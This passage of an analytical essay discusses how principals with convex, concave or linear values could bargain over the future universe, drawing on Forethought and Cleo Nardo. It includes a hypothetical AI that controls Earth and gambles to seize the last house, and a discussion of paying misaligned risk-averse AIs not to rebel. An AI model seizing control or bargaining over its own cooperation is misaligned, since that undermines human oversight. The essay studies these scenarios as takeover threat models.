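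### Bets between convex and concave principals

Principals can also bet on things that are uncertain anyway. In a story in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, don't know whether they will be poor or rich. They are equally likely to end up with 10 pieces of gold each or 40 each. Amicus has k = 1/2 and Vespasian has k = 2. They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus 5 pieces if they turn out poor, and Amicus will give Vespasian 5 if they turn out rich. Each still gets 25 pieces on average, but the bet makes Vespasian's wealth vary more and Amicus's vary less.

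Vespasian's expected utility rises from 850 to 1,025. According to the essay, Amicus's rises from 4.47 to 4.89, but the first figure has two digits swapped and should be 4.74 (half of √10 plus half of √40), so his gain is only about a third of the one reported. A bolder pact, in which Vespasian gave up all 10 pieces when poor and received 10 when rich, would be better for both of them, raising his expected utility to 1,250 and Amicus's to 4.97.

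Commenters on the essay suggest other trades. Two strongly convex agents could toss a coin, weighted by how much each already has, and the loser would hand over everything. Both gain in expectation under any convex power function. At k = 2, agents who hold 70% and 30% of everything have utilities of 0.49 and 0.09, and gambling for the whole raises their expected utilities to 0.7 and 0.3. A strongly convex agent and a less convex one could instead make a larger version of the friends' pact by betting on the size of the universe, with the first getting a larger share if it is big and a smaller share if it is small.

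Extremely convex agents may even accept very little in a deal, since a tiny chance of getting everything can be worth more to them than a large, certain share. The essay imagines an AI system whose utility doubles with every unit of memory it gains. It controls the whole Earth except one house, whose owner has a bomb that would destroy everything in reach. The AI tries to seize the house even though its plan has only a 1 in 80 billion chance of working. In the essay, success would multiply its utility by 2 to the power of 300 billion. That exponent should be at least a thousand times larger, given the 300 terabytes of memory the site could hold, but the error doesn't matter because 37 doublings are enough to outweigh odds of 80 billion to one.

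A commenter proposes a better deal for the owner. The owner promises the AI a slightly higher probability of getting the house than its own plan offers, and the AI agrees to give back the world and shut down if it does not get the house. An agent with this utility function should accept because the deal improves its chance of getting the house, even though it would not give up the world for any guaranteed compensation.

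Another commenter expects that people will almost never have to deal with a powerful convex agent, because such agents keep gambling until they have lost everything. Whether they all do depends on whom they gamble against. If 1,024 convex agents with equal holdings play double or nothing against one another, after ten rounds 1,023 of them have nothing and one has everything the group started with. Fair bets therefore make powerful convex agents rarer but correspondingly more powerful.

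### Holding people to the draw

An all-or-nothing principal who loses the draw is left with nothing she values, so she has no reason to accept the result and would welcome any chance of overturning it, however small. Someone with k = 1/2 and a ninety-ninth of everything would not risk that share on a rebellion with less than a 10% chance of winning the whole. With twenty ticket holders, the most likely outcome is that the other eighty people divide everything and are fairly content, while the twenty look for a way to undo the division.

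If she wins, the other 99 must hand over everything while they still hold almost all the power. Each could expect a utility of about 0.1 if they refused and divided everything among themselves. If the agreement reserves something for the losers, they must also trust the winner to respect it when nobody can force her to. A commenter on the essay about convex agents makes the same objection to the deal over the house.

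The unbreakable contracts that Forethought hopes superintelligent AI could provide would solve both problems. But any enforcer strong enough to deliver the whole world to a winner could also keep it for itself or for whoever built the enforcer. The majority also might not hold the lottery at all. Forethought warns that under majority rule, the majority could ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. And a believer who regards drawing lots for a shrine as a betrayal will not want to take part.

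### Giving each side what it cares about most

People don't need a draw if they want different enough things. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources could almost fully satisfy both. Suppose most people would be content with a free and happy society on a fairly modest scale, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the minority could take every other reachable galaxy. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* puts the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion, so the total utilitarians would give up one part in 20 billion of what they want.

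This works because one side needs quantity and the other doesn't. The two sides may also want different kinds of resources, for example if one wants habitable planets and the other wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some people may care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies, or want their benefits sooner than others do. Groups may also have different attitudes to a risk that nobody can remove, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

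Similar views can be harder to reconcile than dissimilar ones. In Forethought's example of two worshippers of different gods and an environmentalist, the environmentalist might agree with either worshipper on a world where everyone worships that worshipper's god and most of the land stays wild. The two worshippers cannot both get what they want, because each wants everyone to worship their own god and no activity counts as worshipping both. Two religions that each hope to convert all of humanity are in the same position. They can trade land and money, but such trades don't address their disagreement.

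Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* puts a limit on what two linear principals can gain by combining their aims. If each controls one galaxy, they can at best make both galaxies serve both of them almost perfectly, which doubles what each would have had alone. Gaining a hundredfold this way would require an arrangement that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems at once.

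The essay proposes that people with linear values could all work towards something they share. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each, and each values their private project a thousand times as much as some common good, such as flourishing civilisations. If everyone devotes their galaxy to the common good, each person gets a million galaxies' worth of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better for them than one galaxy devoted to their private project.

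A similar bargain could attract convex principals, although Forethought doesn't discuss them in this connection. A lottery among a hundred equals is worth 0.01 as much as total victory to each, whatever their utility function. If an all-or-nothing believer values a world without hunger or disease even 0.02 as much as total victory, she should prefer a guarantee of that world to the lottery. With only two principals, the shared aim must be worth more than half as much as victory, so this remedy suits large groups far better. It fails if someone cares about nothing except their own vision. It also requires taxes or something like them, because everybody would rather other people paid for the common good.

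### Near and distant resources

In *Stratified Utopia*, the essayist Cleo Nardo applies the idea of resource-compatibility to the whole reachable universe. Nardo calls values mundane if they concern the near future and the physical world and human-scale quantities can satisfy them, as with raising children or being admired by friends. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, count all times equally and keep gaining from more resources. Mundane values would get Earth and its surroundings, and exotic values would get the distant galaxies.

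Nardo illustrates this with two values, one that weights nearby resources 100 times as heavily as distant ones and one that does the reverse. If each gets half of both kinds, each scores 50.5 out of a possible 101. If each gets all of the kind it prefers and none of the other, both score 100. Two standard theories of bargaining lead to this second division. One maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

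Such a division can satisfy principals with very convex values. Suppose we express a principal's score as a fraction of the maximum, and her utility is that fraction raised to the power k. The table shows the largest k at which she would still prefer the division to a coin toss for everything.

| How much more each side cares about its preferred kind | Score from the division | Highest k at which she prefers the division |
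|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50% | 1 |
| 2 times | 67% | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 91% | 7.3 |
| 100 times | 99% | 69.7 |

In Nardo's example, only someone very close to all-or-nothing would still want the coin toss. But Nardo thinks a future like this has only about a 5% chance, based on multiplying four rough guesses: a 75% chance that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence, 45% that their holders still want different resources when the time comes, and 30% that the division lasts.

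Concern for status could upset the scheme, because someone who wants to outrank the neighbours might want distant galaxies too. Nardo replies that people show off with expensive things, not heavy ones, and distant galaxies would be cheap for their size. Both sides would have reason to agree not to race for them. Nardo also suggests blocking the flow of information from the outer regions to the inner ones. This might protect people whose pride depends on not knowing what others have, but it would not help a believer who thinks rivals defile the world by existing.

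Universal faiths fit the scheme only if "everyone" means everyone nearby. If people settle the distant galaxies, almost all minds will eventually live there. A believer who wants every mind to share her faith would then see Earth as a tiny part of what she wants, however devout its people were.

Contested holy places don't fit the scheme either. When only one group cares about a holy place, the lack of a substitute helps the scheme, because it keeps that group's wishes close to home. But Nardo admitted to a reader that some people would mourn if nobody rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount, while others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque made way for it. Either outcome would break Nardo's principle that the best future should contain nothing anyone would mourn. For such places, a symbolic concession may achieve more than offering any number of stars.

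The same reader objected that people who see wild nature as full of suffering can't compromise with people who could not bear a wholly managed world. Nardo answered that people who worry about wild animal suffering usually care about scale, so they would gain more from distant galaxies than from Earth. But Nardo had no good answer for someone who cared only whether there was any suffering on Earth, and said only that such values seem rare.

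### What abundance does to the curve

Whether a future group would contain many convex principals depends partly on how people's wants change as they get richer. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes humans as typically risk-averse in resources, and suggests this is a large part of why they rarely try to take over the world. The paper recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse too, so that if their goals turned out harmful, people could pay them not to rebel.

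Consider an AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe. If its value is linear, it will want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. Forethought compares it with an AI whose utility from w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This utility levels off so quickly that a few hundred dollars are worth almost as much as everything. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, about $394 is enough to buy its cooperation. If it thinks the chance is only 49%, no sum is enough. For an AI this easily satiated, the security of a share matters far more than its size. Someone with k = 1/2 is also risk-averse, but she would need at least a quarter of the universe to give up an even chance of all of it. People can therefore be risk-averse without being willing to settle for little.

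This caution may fade if, as Forethought suggests, very rich people turn to the wants for which the value of further spending falls most slowly. Suppose one person gets a value of √x from spending x on comforts, and has a faint wish to collect galaxies, worth 0.01 per unit spent. She spends her first 2,500 units on comforts and everything after that on galaxies. A second person has the same two wants and a still fainter convex one, worth a millionth of the square of what he spends on it.

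| Size of the whole | Value of half, as a fraction of the whole, for the first person | For the second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

While the whole is small, both people behave like someone with k = 1/2, so their choices don't show which is which. When the whole is very large, the first is almost indifferent between half of it and a coin toss for all of it, and the second behaves like someone with k = 2. Abundance can therefore reveal a convex want that was too weak to notice, but it can't create one, and it never makes the first person prefer the toss.

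Self-interested preferences can also be linear, meaning that each additional unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Forethought mentions people who would value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or who want more and more shrines to their own image. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This weakly suggests that much greater wealth would not make people much more generous, but it is weak evidence about whether their preferences are linear, because the other 94% could serve either kind of preference. Forethought's guesses, which it describes as rough, imply that about one person in ten would have approximately linear preferences.

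Competition may also favour linear values. Forethought expects people with diminishing returns to resources to willingly swap uncertain claims on distant space for safe resources near home, since that gets them what they want. If so, they would end up with a small part of the total, and principals with linear values could control most resources while remaining a minority of the population.

The timing of an agreement therefore matters. Forethought notes that in a bargain struck today, many people might get most of what they want just from goods whose value to them levels off quickly. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods, and their remaining wants are linear (twice the resources are worth twice as much to them) and much harder to satisfy. In the table, the first person would accept a quarter of a small whole instead of a coin toss for all of it, but would want almost half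 of a large whole.

### Total utilitarians and their neighbours

Total utilitarianism is the standard example of a linear view of the long-run future. On this view, if twice the resources can support twice as many equally happy lives, they are worth twice as much. *No Easy Eutopia* measures the value of a future by comparing it with gambles between the best feasible future and human extinction, an approach similar to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. On a linear view, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way has one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Someone with this view would therefore prefer a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal universe, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system.

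Total utilitarians with a linear view value a utopia in proportion to its share of the universe, so they give a utopia in one solar system very little value. They still gain from partial success in proportion to its size. Like others with linear values, they are indifferent between a gamble for the whole universe and a guaranteed share equal to their chance of winning it.

Other principals can offer those who want the whole more than their proportional share if they accept a certain split. Suppose 99 principals with k = 1/2 share the world with one total utilitarian who holds a ticket with a 1% chance of winning everything. The ticket lowers the expected utility of each of the 99 to 0.0995, which they could also get by dividing 98% of everything for certain. They can therefore offer him up to almost 2% of everything to give up the ticket, and he should accept anything over 1%. Two linear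 principals have no such reason to trade, because neither minds the risk.

On a superlinear view, twice the resources would be worth more than twice as much. Forethought calls such views "ultra-fanatical" because their holders would accept a high probability of extinction in exchange for settling space slightly faster. It considers them very implausible as moral views, but people can still hold them. A commenter on the essay about convex agents adds that if the universe might be unboundedly large, a convex agent's expected utility may be infinite, which would leave it with no sensible way to compare a chance at the whole with a share of it.

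Bounded views set an upper limit on how good the future can be. Forethought argues that many of them still don't make a split easy, as they would if a modest share came close to the limit. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, then anything humans do adds only a tiny amount to the total. Over so small a range, the value curve is almost a straight line, so the holder behaves like a total utilitarian.

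If the limit applies only to the difference humans make, the value of a split depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose it counts them separately, each with its own limit, and regards a good society around a single star as already more than halfway to the limit on goodness. Then one star's worth of misery among 10²² flourishing stars is more than halfway to the limit on badness, and the future has less than half its possible value. For someone with this view, a split would fail if even one rival used a single star for cruelty, however large her own share. If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, a few miserable stars hardly matter and a split can suit her well. Forethought finds this second kind of view hard to defend, partly because a tiny change in the balance of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal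 one.
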